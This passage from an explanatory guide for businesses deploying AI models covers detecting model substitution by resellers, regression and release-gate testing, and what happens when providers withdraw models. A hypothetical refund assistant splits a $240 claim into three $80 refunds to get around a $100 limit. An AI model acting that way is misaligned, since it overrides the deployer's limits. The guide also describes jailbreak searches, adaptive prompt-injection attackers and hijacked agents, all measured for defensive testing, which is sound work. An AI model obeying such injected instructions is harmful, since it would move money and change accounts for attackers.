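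The four-day rule prevents many false alarms, but it would also have missed a fault as short as the one that put stray characters into two Opus models' answers for about three days in August 2025. A company that needs faster warning could respond to a single high score by immediately rerunning the check with more samples, which costs almost nothing at these prices.

### Has a cheaper model answered some of the requests?

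A customer can use the same statistics to compare a service with a trusted source of the same model instead of with the service's own past behavior. This comparison matters most to a company that buys access through a reseller, also called a relay, which could save money by serving something cheaper under the advertised name.

If the reseller replaces the model completely, a customer can find out for a few cents. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model five trivial questions, such as to pick a number or a colour from a list, 50 times each. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the pattern of answers can identify the model. In tests that included the real model and 15 substitutes, the method was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four advertised models the researchers examined most closely.

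However, an honest service can fail the same test. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its settings. When they added an instruction to answer directly, or one to answer in lower case, DeepSeek's Flash model failed at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable, passing at least 69% of audits under each of the minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. A reseller might add a system prompt for harmless reasons, and a customer can't use this test to tell that apart from a different model.

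*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting, relies on behaviour that such settings don't affect. It uses questions with numerical answers at the edge of what a model knows, where the model may be wrong but gives the same wrong answer each time, while other models give different ones. The auditor gets the trusted model to propose such questions and keeps those it answers consistently under several prompts and settings. The auditor then puts them to the suspect service and counts the answers that differ from the trusted model's.

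The test allows for the trusted model sometimes giving different answers to the same question. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differed from its earlier ones on 1.3% of its 224 questions. At 99% confidence, its true rate could be as high as about 4.4%, so the test flags a service only if its answers differ from the trusted model's too often for a 4.4% rate to explain. It flagged a relay whose answers differed on 43.8% of the questions but not one whose answers differed on 5.4%.

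KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement model was in the same or a lower price tier, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine model. The researchers then repeated the comparison on five models with six combinations of role prompts, temperatures and retrieved text. KBF detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 checks of genuine models. The test by Gao and colleagues also detected all 60 substitutions but raised false alarms in 29 of the 30 checks of genuine models.

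Substitution is harder to detect when only some requests go to the cheaper model. In simulations with two rounds of questions, a budget model had to answer 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models, before KBF detected 95% of cases. For substitutes of a similar class, the share had to be 22% to 55%.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for detecting a substitute model that answers only a small share of requests. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model, and runs that model to calculate how surprising each of the service's answers would be if the model had written it. An unusual temperature or a penalty on repeated words tends to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, whereas a substitute that answers one request in ten adds a few very surprising answers to an otherwise normal batch. The test therefore adjusts the assumed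 temperature until the batch as a whole looks typical, then counts the answers whose surprise is still more than three standard deviations above the expected level.

The auditor must also decide how many surprising answers an honest service could produce. Honest hosts use different settings and rarely document them, so no single number is right. Mei and colleagues simulated 16 to 19 legitimate configurations for each type of test and based the limit on the one that produced the most surprising answers. When they left out the configurations with repetition penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of short-answer audits. But a limit high enough to protect every honest host also makes a dishonest one harder to detect. When the researchers calibrated two older tests in the same way, including the one by Gao and colleagues, neither ever detected the main substitutes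 at a share of 10%.

API-TAIL raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 honest endpoints. With 200 requests, it detected a substitute model answering 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. The previous release of the advertised model was the hardest substitute to detect. With short answers, the test detected it 33% or 42% of the time, depending on the provider. With longer answers from the developer's own platform, the test detected the old release at most 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of the requests.

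| Test | What the auditor needs | Cost of one audit | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial choices (Miao and colleagues) | Text from the service and from a trusted endpoint | $0.003 to $0.048 for 250 requests | An honest service with changed settings |
| KBF (Fang and colleagues) | Text from the service and from a trusted endpoint | Up to $0.67, for GPT-6 Astra, after preparing the questions | A similar model that answers a small share of requests |
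| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | Text from the service and the advertised model's weights | Under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor | The previous release of the same model |

A customer of Claude or GPT can't use API-TAIL, because those models' weights aren't public. The customer could use either of the other two methods, but an alarm wouldn't prove fraud. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six relay platforms. Six of the seven flagged endpoints offered Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, and the researchers say finding the causes would require independent evidence.

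Tests can also disagree because they measure different things. *AgentProv* (2026) compares an agent's choice of tools rather than the wording of its answers. It accepted seven of nine endpoints as genuine, while the test by Gao and colleagues accepted one. Hidden system prompts may explain much of the gap, since they can change the wording without affecting the choice of tool. For an assistant that issues refunds, a change in tool choice would matter more than a change in wording, so the retailer might reasonably prefer a test like AgentProv.

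### Changes the tests miss, and alarms that don't explain themselves

Some services don't show the customer the output that a test needs. Many models now reason before they answer, and B3IT needs the first word of that reasoning. It failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints that served OpenAI's gpt-oss models and hid the reasoning. Hosts may also ignore the temperature setting, which Mei and colleagues found at 6 of the 36 endpoints they classified. B3IT requires a temperature at or near zero, so it may not work on those endpoints.

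A change that affects only certain requests is also easy to miss. If a provider tightens a cybersecurity classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, the model will probably answer a one-word prompt as before. A B3IT check sends only 15 requests, so it can easily miss rare faults too, such as Anthropic's routing error in early August 2025.

The retailer can cover part of this gap by adding a slower test. Gao and colleagues designed their method to work with any prompts, so the retailer could run it once a week on 25 old customer emails, with its real system prompt and tools. That would cost more than B3IT but would be more likely to detect a new classifier that blocks complaints about burns. The retailer must keep its own settings fixed between the two samples, because the test would also detect the retailer's own edits.

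An alarm also doesn't show what changed. New weights, a different kind of chip or an added system prompt can each trigger one, and only the provider can say which it was. Abraham and Bucknall therefore regard their work on disclosure as a complement to these detection methods.

The customer also can't tell from an alarm whether the service has become safer. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) measured how often agents carried out the tool calls that an attack was meant to cause. Between the first and second halves of one series of tests, the rate rose from 27.4% to 81.0% for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 38.9% to 4.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, although the endpoint names stayed the same. The causes are unknown. A B3IT alarm could have accompanied either shift, so the retailer needs to rerun its hostile-email tests after any alarm. Until it has the results, it could lower the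 refund limit or send more claims to human staff.

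## Is a newer model at least as secure as the one it replaces?

A newer model is often more secure than the one it replaces, but not reliably enough for a deployer to skip testing. Providers tend to compare models by average scores over many tasks, and an average can rise even if the new model fails at something one customer depends on. Echterhoff and colleagues found that updates that improved overall performance still introduced "negative flips", cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

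Suppose the retailer runs the same 200 cases on its refund assistant before and after a change of snapshot:

| Test group | Cases | Old version correct | New version correct | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about orders | 100 | 88 | 96 | 2 |
| Refund decisions | 60 | 50 | 55 | 3 |
| Product-safety complaints | 20 | 17 | 18 | 0 |
| Hostile emails | 20 | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| All | 200 | 175 (87.5%) | 186 (93.0%) | 8 |

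A team that looked only at the total would release the new version, even though it grants refunds in response to three hostile emails that the old version resisted. Group totals can also hide flips. The new version gets five more refund decisions right overall because it fixed eight and broke three. The retailer needs to compare the versions case by case and read every flip.

### Four generations of Gemma

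*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) measured how well four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models resist jailbreaks. The models came out between 2024 and 2026 and range from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters.

Mitra used a search method called MAP-Elites to develop new attacks for each model. The program starts from 400 harmful requests in a public benchmark and combines them with strategies, such as role play, and with ways of encoding the text. A small language model scores each reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a harmful and relevant answer. The program keeps the highest-scoring attack found so far for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm, which stops the search from settling on a single kind of attack. It alters and mixes these attacks to make new ones, for 200 rounds.

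The final attacks drew harmful answers 21.3% of the time from Gemma 1, 19.0% from Gemma 2, 33.7% from Gemma 3 and 12.3% from Gemma 4. Gemma 3 also did worst when Mitra sent the 400 requests unaltered, at 11.3% against about 5% for each of the others. The rates for individual topics changed much more. On cybercrime, the rate rose from 47.2% for Gemma 2 to 83.3% for Gemma 3, then fell to 1.9% for Gemma 4. On misinformation, it rose from 16.7% to 79.6%, then fell only to 52.8%, so Gemma 4 was much weaker than Gemma 2 on that topic despite being the safest generation overall.

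Mitra also replayed the attacks found on each generation against the other three, and only 1.4% to 7.9% of them drew a harmful answer. A team that kept a list of attacks found on Gemma 2 and replayed them after moving to Gemma 3 would have seen fewer than 7% succeed. It might have concluded that the new model was safer, even though a fresh search on Gemma 3 would have succeeded about a third of the time.

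The evidence for the drop at Gemma 3 is suggestive. Mitra ran the search three times per model, and every Gemma 3 run was worse than every run for Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. With only three runs each, though, two equally secure models would separate this completely by chance one time in ten. A larger judge model also agreed with only 74% of the "harmful" labels it checked. Mitra suspects that image input, which was new in Gemma 3, disturbed the model's safety training, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and did best.

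Release dates are an equally poor guide to safety across other open-weight families. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open-weight models and found that newer releases of Qwen and Mistral were safer than their predecessors. But three models from other developers, all released between July and September 2025, did worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from July 2024.

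### Prompt injection in commercial models

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed comparisons of successive models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, reported that the model was less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7 in several settings. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in every setting it tested. The table shows the share of attempted injections that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards.

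| Setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.46% | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| Coding | 2.34% | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Browsing the web | 40.0% | 31.5% | 3.70% |

A company that switched from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made a screen-operating agent about 15 times as likely to be hijacked on each attempt, and a browsing agent somewhat less likely. With safeguards on, 5.11% of attempts against screen-operating agents still succeeded with Opus 4.8, compared with 0.61% with Opus 4.7, although the card's summary says that safeguards close the gap between the two models in practice. Anthropic adds these safeguards to most of its own agent products, so a retailer that calls the model through the API can't assume it has them.

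Opus 5's improvement is large, but the figures may overstate it because testers developed the browsing attacks against Opus 4.7, and the automated attacker in the coding test had trained on earlier models.

Anthropic also reports its competitors' results on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks, which the security-testing company Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheap model that the retailer's developer might use to process short emails. A company that moves to a newer generation can therefore end up with a model that is more vulnerable to these attacks.

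Independent tests of agents also found that some newer models were more secure than their predecessors and others were less secure. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on 19 models working through a command line. A judge model rated 26.3% of attacks on GPT-5 as successful, compared with 12.6% on GPT-5.4. Checks for concrete damage, such as altered credentials, showed a smaller drop, from 25.8% to 19.6%. The judged rate rose from 17.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though the newer model also faced 20 attacks that the older one didn't.

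The software that connects a model to its tools affected the results too. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks on the same models inside two commercial coding agents, only 102 worked again. Published rates can help a retailer decide which models to test, but they don't predict how its own assistant will behave.

Jailbreak resistance can also fall in a minor update. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried 7,826 harmful requests with two kinds of automated attack. The attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1 and claims only that resistance fell, not by how much. A stronger attacker wouldn't explain why resistance to child-safety attacks improved slightly in the same update. Anthropic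 called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the external prompt injection benchmark. Resistance to jailbreaks and to prompt injections can change independently, so a deployer has to test for both.

Older results are also mixed. *PrompTrend* (2025) reports that the failure rate fell from 1.9% in GPT-4 to 0.6% in GPT-4.5, but rose from 1.3% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.1% in Claude 4 Sonnet. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found meaningful differences even between snapshots of the same OpenAI model, so test results should always include the snapshot's identifier.

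### Pinning a version or updating at once

Pinning a model version keeps its known flaws, while updating immediately introduces behaviour that nobody has tested in the deployer's product. In the Opus figures, a company with a screen-operating agent that took every update at once would have seen the attack success rate rise from 0.46% to 7.14% in May. A company that had pinned Opus 4.8 would still have had a rate of 7.14% in July, when a model with a rate of 0.54% was available.

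Pinning also gives attackers more time. If someone publishes an injection that works on a popular snapshot, every customer still using that snapshot stays exposed to it. But the retailer knows how the pinned version handled last month's emails and can build safeguards in code around its weak points.

Most deployers would do well to pin their current version, start testing a new one on the day it comes out, and set a deadline for deciding whether to adopt it. The retailer might give itself two weeks to either adopt the new version or write down why not. Without a deadline, a deployer can easily end up never updating. If the new version fixes an attack that criminals are already using on the retailer, waiting two weeks may be riskier than adopting it untested. The retailer could then update immediately and lower the refund limit until the tests are done.

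### Written requirements, grouped tests and a gate

Chishti and colleagues propose a method for deciding whether to release an update. The deployer writes down what the system must do, with a measurable threshold for each requirement. It then builds a regression suite, a fixed set of tests run on each new version to find what has become worse, and groups the tests by the kind of risk they cover. A release gate compares each group's result with its threshold and holds the update for review if any group falls short.

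The example is an assistant that writes code. Its database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, all its structured output must be in the right format, and the security tests must find no violations. The gate doesn't average scores across these groups, so good formatting can't make up for a security failure. A gate like this would have stopped the retailer's new snapshot because of the three hostile emails.

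The researchers tried the method with 25 coding prompts on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They entered the prompts by hand in the chat interface, ran each one three to five times and judged some of the results by inspection. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable, but structured output often changed. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra metadata, which could break a program that reads them.

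The trial shows only that a small team can find incompatibilities this way, not how many it would miss. The seven models differ in size and price as well as age, so many of the differences between them aren't the result of an update. The chat interface also didn't show which version was answering. Even a prompt that passed five times out of five could have a true failure rate of 45%. Chishti and colleagues call the trial exploratory and say they chose their thresholds by intuition.

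### How many tests a gate needs

If a version has a true failure rate p and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 tests, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the assistant passes all 300 tests with hostile emails, the retailer can be 95% confident that the failure rate on emails of that kind is below about 1%. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Even if the assistant had passed all 20 hostile emails in the table, the limit would be about 14%.

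A gate that allows no failures also blocks many good versions. A version with a true failure rate of 0.2% would fail at least one of the 300 tests 45% of the time. The retailer can decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but then it needs about 475 tests to support the same claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

Showing that a new version is worse than the old one takes more tests. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the retailer needs about 770 tests on each version to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 3%, and about 2,300 to tell 1% from 2%. A small regression suite can therefore catch a collapse in security but will usually miss a modest decline.

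These calculations assume that the tests are independent. The same email can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so the retailer should run important cases several times, but running 30 emails ten times each does not give 300 independent tests. If each email either always works on the model or never does, the repeats add no information, and passing all 300 runs shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

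Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.7 show how unevenly a model's failures can be spread across scenarios. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and 0.46% of all attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, about 60% of the scenarios would have had at least one success. Testing with varied emails helps the retailer find its weak spots, and repeating the tests shows how often an attacker could exploit each one.

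### Why fixed tests miss attackers who adapt

An attacker who fails can change the wording and try again, but a fixed suite sends the same emails every time. A provider may also have trained its new model on attacks like the ones in the suite. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. In its own testing, Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures, at first found no successful injections in coding tasks against Anthropic's latest models. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version against older models. With 200 attempts per scenario, this version succeeded in 57.5% of scenarios against Opus 4.8.

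This kind of test is harsher than most real attacks because, as Anthropic points out, real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and risk detection when they try repeatedly. But someone who emails the retailer from new addresses can easily make many attempts, and the assistant's replies may reveal which ones came close.

Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. For security, the fresh set should include attacks that a person or program developed against the new version. Mitra's replays show why attacks developed against the old version aren't enough.

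### Counting changed outcomes

A deployer also needs to know which ordinary decisions an update has changed. Abbas and colleagues define a drift statistic for this:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from the system's normal traffic, and g is the type of outcome a version produces for it, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. D is therefore the share of requests whose outcome type changes between versions.

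Suppose the retailer runs both versions on 500 recent emails and 30 outcomes differ, so D is 6%. If 18 of those 30 changed from "pass to a person" to "refund", staff should read those 18 first. A high D is a reason to look closer but not in itself a failure, because the changes may be improvements.

Some of the differences will be due to chance. If a version refunds a certain claim nine times out of ten, two runs of it will disagree on that claim 18% of the time. The retailer should therefore run the old version twice and measure how often the two runs disagree. D also doesn't count changes within one outcome type, such as a refund of $80 where the old version paid $40, so the retailer needs to check the amounts separately.

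### Changing the model and the prompt separately

Developers often rewrite the system prompt when they adopt a new model, since the old wording may no longer suit it. If both changes go out together, nobody can tell which one caused a new failure, and one may conceal the effect of the other. Suppose these are the numbers of successful attacks among 300 hostile emails:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
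|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3 | 2 |
| New model | 15 | 3 |

The new model is much easier to manipulate, but the new prompt makes up for it. A team that tested only the old model with the old prompt and the new model with the new prompt would see three failures each time and conclude that nothing had changed. If a developer later shortens the new prompt, the protection may disappear. The retailer should test all four combinations of model and prompt, then release the changes one at a time.

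The same defence can have very different effects on different models. Nguyen and colleagues gave five models instructions against prompt injection, and the average attack success rate on a set of especially vulnerable tasks fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's task completion by 8.6 points but lowered Gemma-3-12B's by 16.9. Another defence, which paraphrased incoming text, lowered attack success on average but raised it for two of the five models.

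In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies keep prompts under version control and retest them whenever the model changes. They also recommend testing continuously, because providers update hosted models on their own schedules.

### A gate for the refund assistant

The retailer could use a gate like this one for each new snapshot:

| Requirement | Test | Passes if |
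|---|---|---|
| A hostile email can't trigger a forbidden refund or change of address | 300 different hostile emails | The assistant attempts no forbidden action |
| Claims above $100 go to a person | 300 different claims above $100 | The assistant pays nothing before a person decides |
| Reports of dangerous products go to a person | 100 different complaints | At least 98 arrive |
| The retailer's code can read every decision | All outputs from the other tests | Every output has the right format |
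| Ordinary decisions don't change unnoticed | 500 recent emails on both versions | Staff have read and accepted every change towards payment |
| The assistant resists new attacks | 20 attack goals, with 200 attempts at each by an attacker that adapts | No attack gets past both the model and the code |

The retailer should test the complete assistant, with its real prompt, classifiers and tools, but with a payment system that moves no money. In tests with hostile emails, it should count every forbidden action the assistant attempts, including those the code blocks. Otherwise, a strong check in the code would hide that the model had become easier to manipulate.

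The snapshot that settled a $240 claim with three $80 refunds would fail the test on claims above $100. The retailer could then keep the old version, or change the code to count refunds per order and run the gate again before switching.

The retailer should run the old version through the release tests at the same time as the new one. If the old version fails on five hostile emails and the new one fails on two, blocking the new version would leave customers with the weaker one. The retailer could adopt the new version and send refund requests to human staff until it has fixed the remaining failures.

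Preparing the tests costs more than running them. At an assumed two cents a run, the roughly 5,700 runs would cost about $114, but someone has to come up with 300 hostile emails that differ in more than wording. The retailer can build the collection over several releases by adding each new attack that works. In the meantime, if it tests 60 different emails and sees no failures, it can claim only that the failure rate is below about 5%.

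## What happens when a provider withdraws a model?

The retailer can put a new snapshot through its release gate because the old one keeps working in the meantime. When a provider withdraws a model, the old version stops working, and the retailer has to use a replacement or hand the work to its staff. Customers often get months to prepare, but in June 2026 customers of two Anthropic models got no notice.

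### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. The order took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

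The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the order most likely rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department uses this power fairly often for chips bound for China, but it had never issued such a broad order.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them maliciously. Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every company would essentially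 halt new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, while others thought the company had invited it by advertising how dangerous its technology was. Most of the public evidence that the bypass was minor comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in saying so.

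On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day with a stricter classifier. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until Anthropic restored access on those platforms.

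There is little documented harm to customers. According to *The State of AI*, running sessions failed and new requests went to a weaker model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes security teams that had been using Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems, and a protest letter from more than a hundred executives at companies including Adobe and Zoom. A British MP quoted by CXM (2026) wrote that hospitals had been piloting the model, but named none. None of these accounts identifies a product that failed or quantifies a loss. One plausible reason, given in Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, is that Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Losing a model that companies had built on for a year would probably have done much more damage.

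### How much notice customers get

| How access ends | Example | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Government order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None |
| Provider cuts off one customer | SK Telecom loses Mythos | None reported |
| Outage | Any hosted model | None, but service usually returns by itself |
| Change of price or plan | Fable 5 leaves subscribers' normal allowance, July 2026 | One week |
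| Retirement of a preview model | OpenAI's previews | Sometimes two weeks |
| Retirement at Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5, November 2026 | At least 60 days |
| A customer's own client bans the provider | Pentagon and Claude, March 2026 | Immediate effect, with up to 180 days for removal |
| Retirement at OpenAI | GPT-5, December 2026 | Six months |

Providers routinely retire models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight models retired from its API in 2026. Around late 2024, most models came with at least six months' notice, according to an older version of Anthropic's policy, *Model Deprecations*. Anthropic now promises 60 days. On 30 September 2026, it announced that it would retire Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November, Cyber Monday. Requests to a retired model fail, so a retailer that had missed the email and was still using Sonnet 4.5 would have lost its assistant on one of the busiest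 shopping days of the year.

OpenAI promises six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model and three months' notice for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. GPT-5 is getting six months' notice and shuts down on 11 December 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are getting three months, which a user on OpenAI's community forum complains is less than the required notice.

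Customers can also lose more than the model when a provider retires it. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down every fine-tuned version. From 6 January 2027, existing customers can't create fine-tuning jobs through its self-serve platform. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its evaluation tools and its store of reusable prompts. A company that kept its regression suite and system prompt there had to move both, possibly while replacing its model. The retailer should keep its own copies of its prompts, tests and past results.

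Some cloud hosts automatically replace a retiring model, which is riskier for security than returning an error message. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* records that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, three weeks before their retirement. A customer who ignored the notice would have had a product that still worked but ran on a model the customer had never tested. Retirement dates can also be hard to establish. In a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a Google customer asks why one Google service listed an October 2026 retirement date for the model while another listed none.

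A provider can also cut off a single customer. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that Anthropic immediately ended SK Telecom's access to Mythos when the White House asked it to. US officials were alarmed by the South Korean telecoms company's alleged ties to China, which it denied. Competitors can lose access too, even when they use a model through another company's product. According to *Anthropic Blocks Third-Party Claude Access, Cuts Competitor API Keys*, xAI lost the use of Claude inside the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic also stopped outside tools from running on its flat-rate subscriptions, which pushed heavy users toward paying by the token.

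### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a company can lose a working model because a client forbids it. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses, and that Anthropic refused.

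On 4 March the Pentagon notified Anthropic that its products were a supply-chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the decision took effect immediately and that the Pentagon barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Two days later, officials ordered Claude removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it received the written determination only on 19 March.

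Hegseth had issued designations under two laws, and the courts have split over them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model could shut down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Writing in late November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree.

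The supply chain risk designations matter to a retailer only if it sells to the Pentagon, in which case it needs to know which of its systems use Claude and for which customers. Government lawyers told the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for other clients, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But the judge later struck down the designation they were describing, and the surviving one may not have the same limits.

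### Why a fallback needs its own security tests

A fallback model affects security as well as availability. It will read the same hostile emails and have the same tools as the model it replaces, and it may be easier to manipulate. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, was easier to manipulate than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a provider's recommended replacement needs testing. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 in August 2026 and recommends Opus 4.8 in its place, although it had found Opus 4.8 less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7 in several settings.

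The substitute may also handle data under different terms or in a different place. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, so a company that had promised its customers zero retention could not have used that model as a fallback. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app writes that it must process data in Canada, but Google's recommended replacements appeared to run only on global, US or EU endpoints. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check customer commitments, data restrictions and validation procedures before rerouting any work. These checks are much easier to do before a model is withdrawn than during the disruption that follows.

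Small technical differences can also matter. Anthropic's newer models return an error if the customer's code sets a temperature other than the default, so code written for Sonnet 4.5 may fail on its replacement. A substitute may also use tools differently. The retailer's old model might look up the order before every refund, even though no rule requires it. If the new model skips that step, it could refund an order that never shipped. Before changing models, the retailer should add code for any check that the old model made without being required to.

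When a provider suspends a popular model, attackers who see the news can guess that many companies have just switched to a substitute in a hurry, and often which one.

### Switching the refund assistant

Suppose the retailer's assistant was running on Fable 5 on 12 June, and its developers had named Opus 4.8 as the fallback but never tested it with the current prompt. Gartner advises companies to choose fallbacks by the risk of the work instead of accepting the provider's default, and to pause anything that can't tolerate a change in safety behaviour. For this assistant, the work to pause is anything that moves money or changes an account. The switch could go as follows:

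1. The retailer's code notices that requests are failing. It retries a few times for errors that suggest an outage, but not when the service replies that the model doesn't exist or is no longer available.
2. The code switches the assistant to a restricted mode, in which it has no tools for refunds or address changes. Opus 4.8 can look up the sender's own orders and draft replies, but staff check each draft before sending it. Staff also decide all refund claims.
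3. Someone confirms that the fallback's data terms allow it to read customers' emails. If they don't, staff write the replies themselves.
4. The security team runs the release gate on Opus 4.8.
5. The assistant gets its powers back one at a time. It may send its own replies once it has passed the tests on output format and dangerous products. It may pay refunds of up to $20 once it has passed the tests on hostile emails, large claims and new attacks, and up to $100 after a week without trouble. Address changes come back last, because one mistake there can cost far more than $100.
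6. The retailer records when the old model stopped, which model replaced it and which powers that model had on each day.

The restricted mode takes a lot of staff time. If 300 of the day's 2,000 emails are refund claims that take six minutes each, and the other 1,700 drafts take a minute each to check, staff need about 58 hours a day. That is more than seven people on eight-hour shifts, starting on a Saturday. A smaller team would have to let customers wait, which is annoying but safer than giving an untested model the refund tool.

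The gate takes about an hour if each of its roughly 5,700 runs takes 30 seconds and the retailer can do 50 at once. But one of the tests compares the old and new versions on 500 recent emails, and the old version, Fable 5, is no longer available. The retailer can do this comparison only if it has saved Fable 5's decisions on those emails. Whenever a version passes the gate, the retailer should save the full results, along with a second run that shows how much the version's decisions vary between runs.

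Testing the fallback in advance would shorten the recovery. Putting a second model through the gate would add only about $114 per release, plus the time staff spend reading the results. The retailer could then restore refunds within hours, after a short check that nothing had changed since the last test. It should also practise switching to the fallback, which can fail for simple reasons such as an expired key or a usage limit set too low.

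Switching back needs the same care, because Fable 5 returned with a new classifier and was not quite the model the retailer had approved. If Opus 4.8 was doing the job well by then, the retailer did not need to hurry.

In a planned retirement, the retailer can do all this while the old model still runs. The retailer should start on the day of the announcement and finish before any busy season that falls within the notice period. For Sonnet 4.5, that meant switching by early November.

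### One provider, several providers or your own hardware

Losing a model is a more serious problem for a company whose product is the model's output than for a retailer whose staff can decide refunds themselves for a few days. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* calls reliance on a single model a fatal liability, which is too strong for the retailer.

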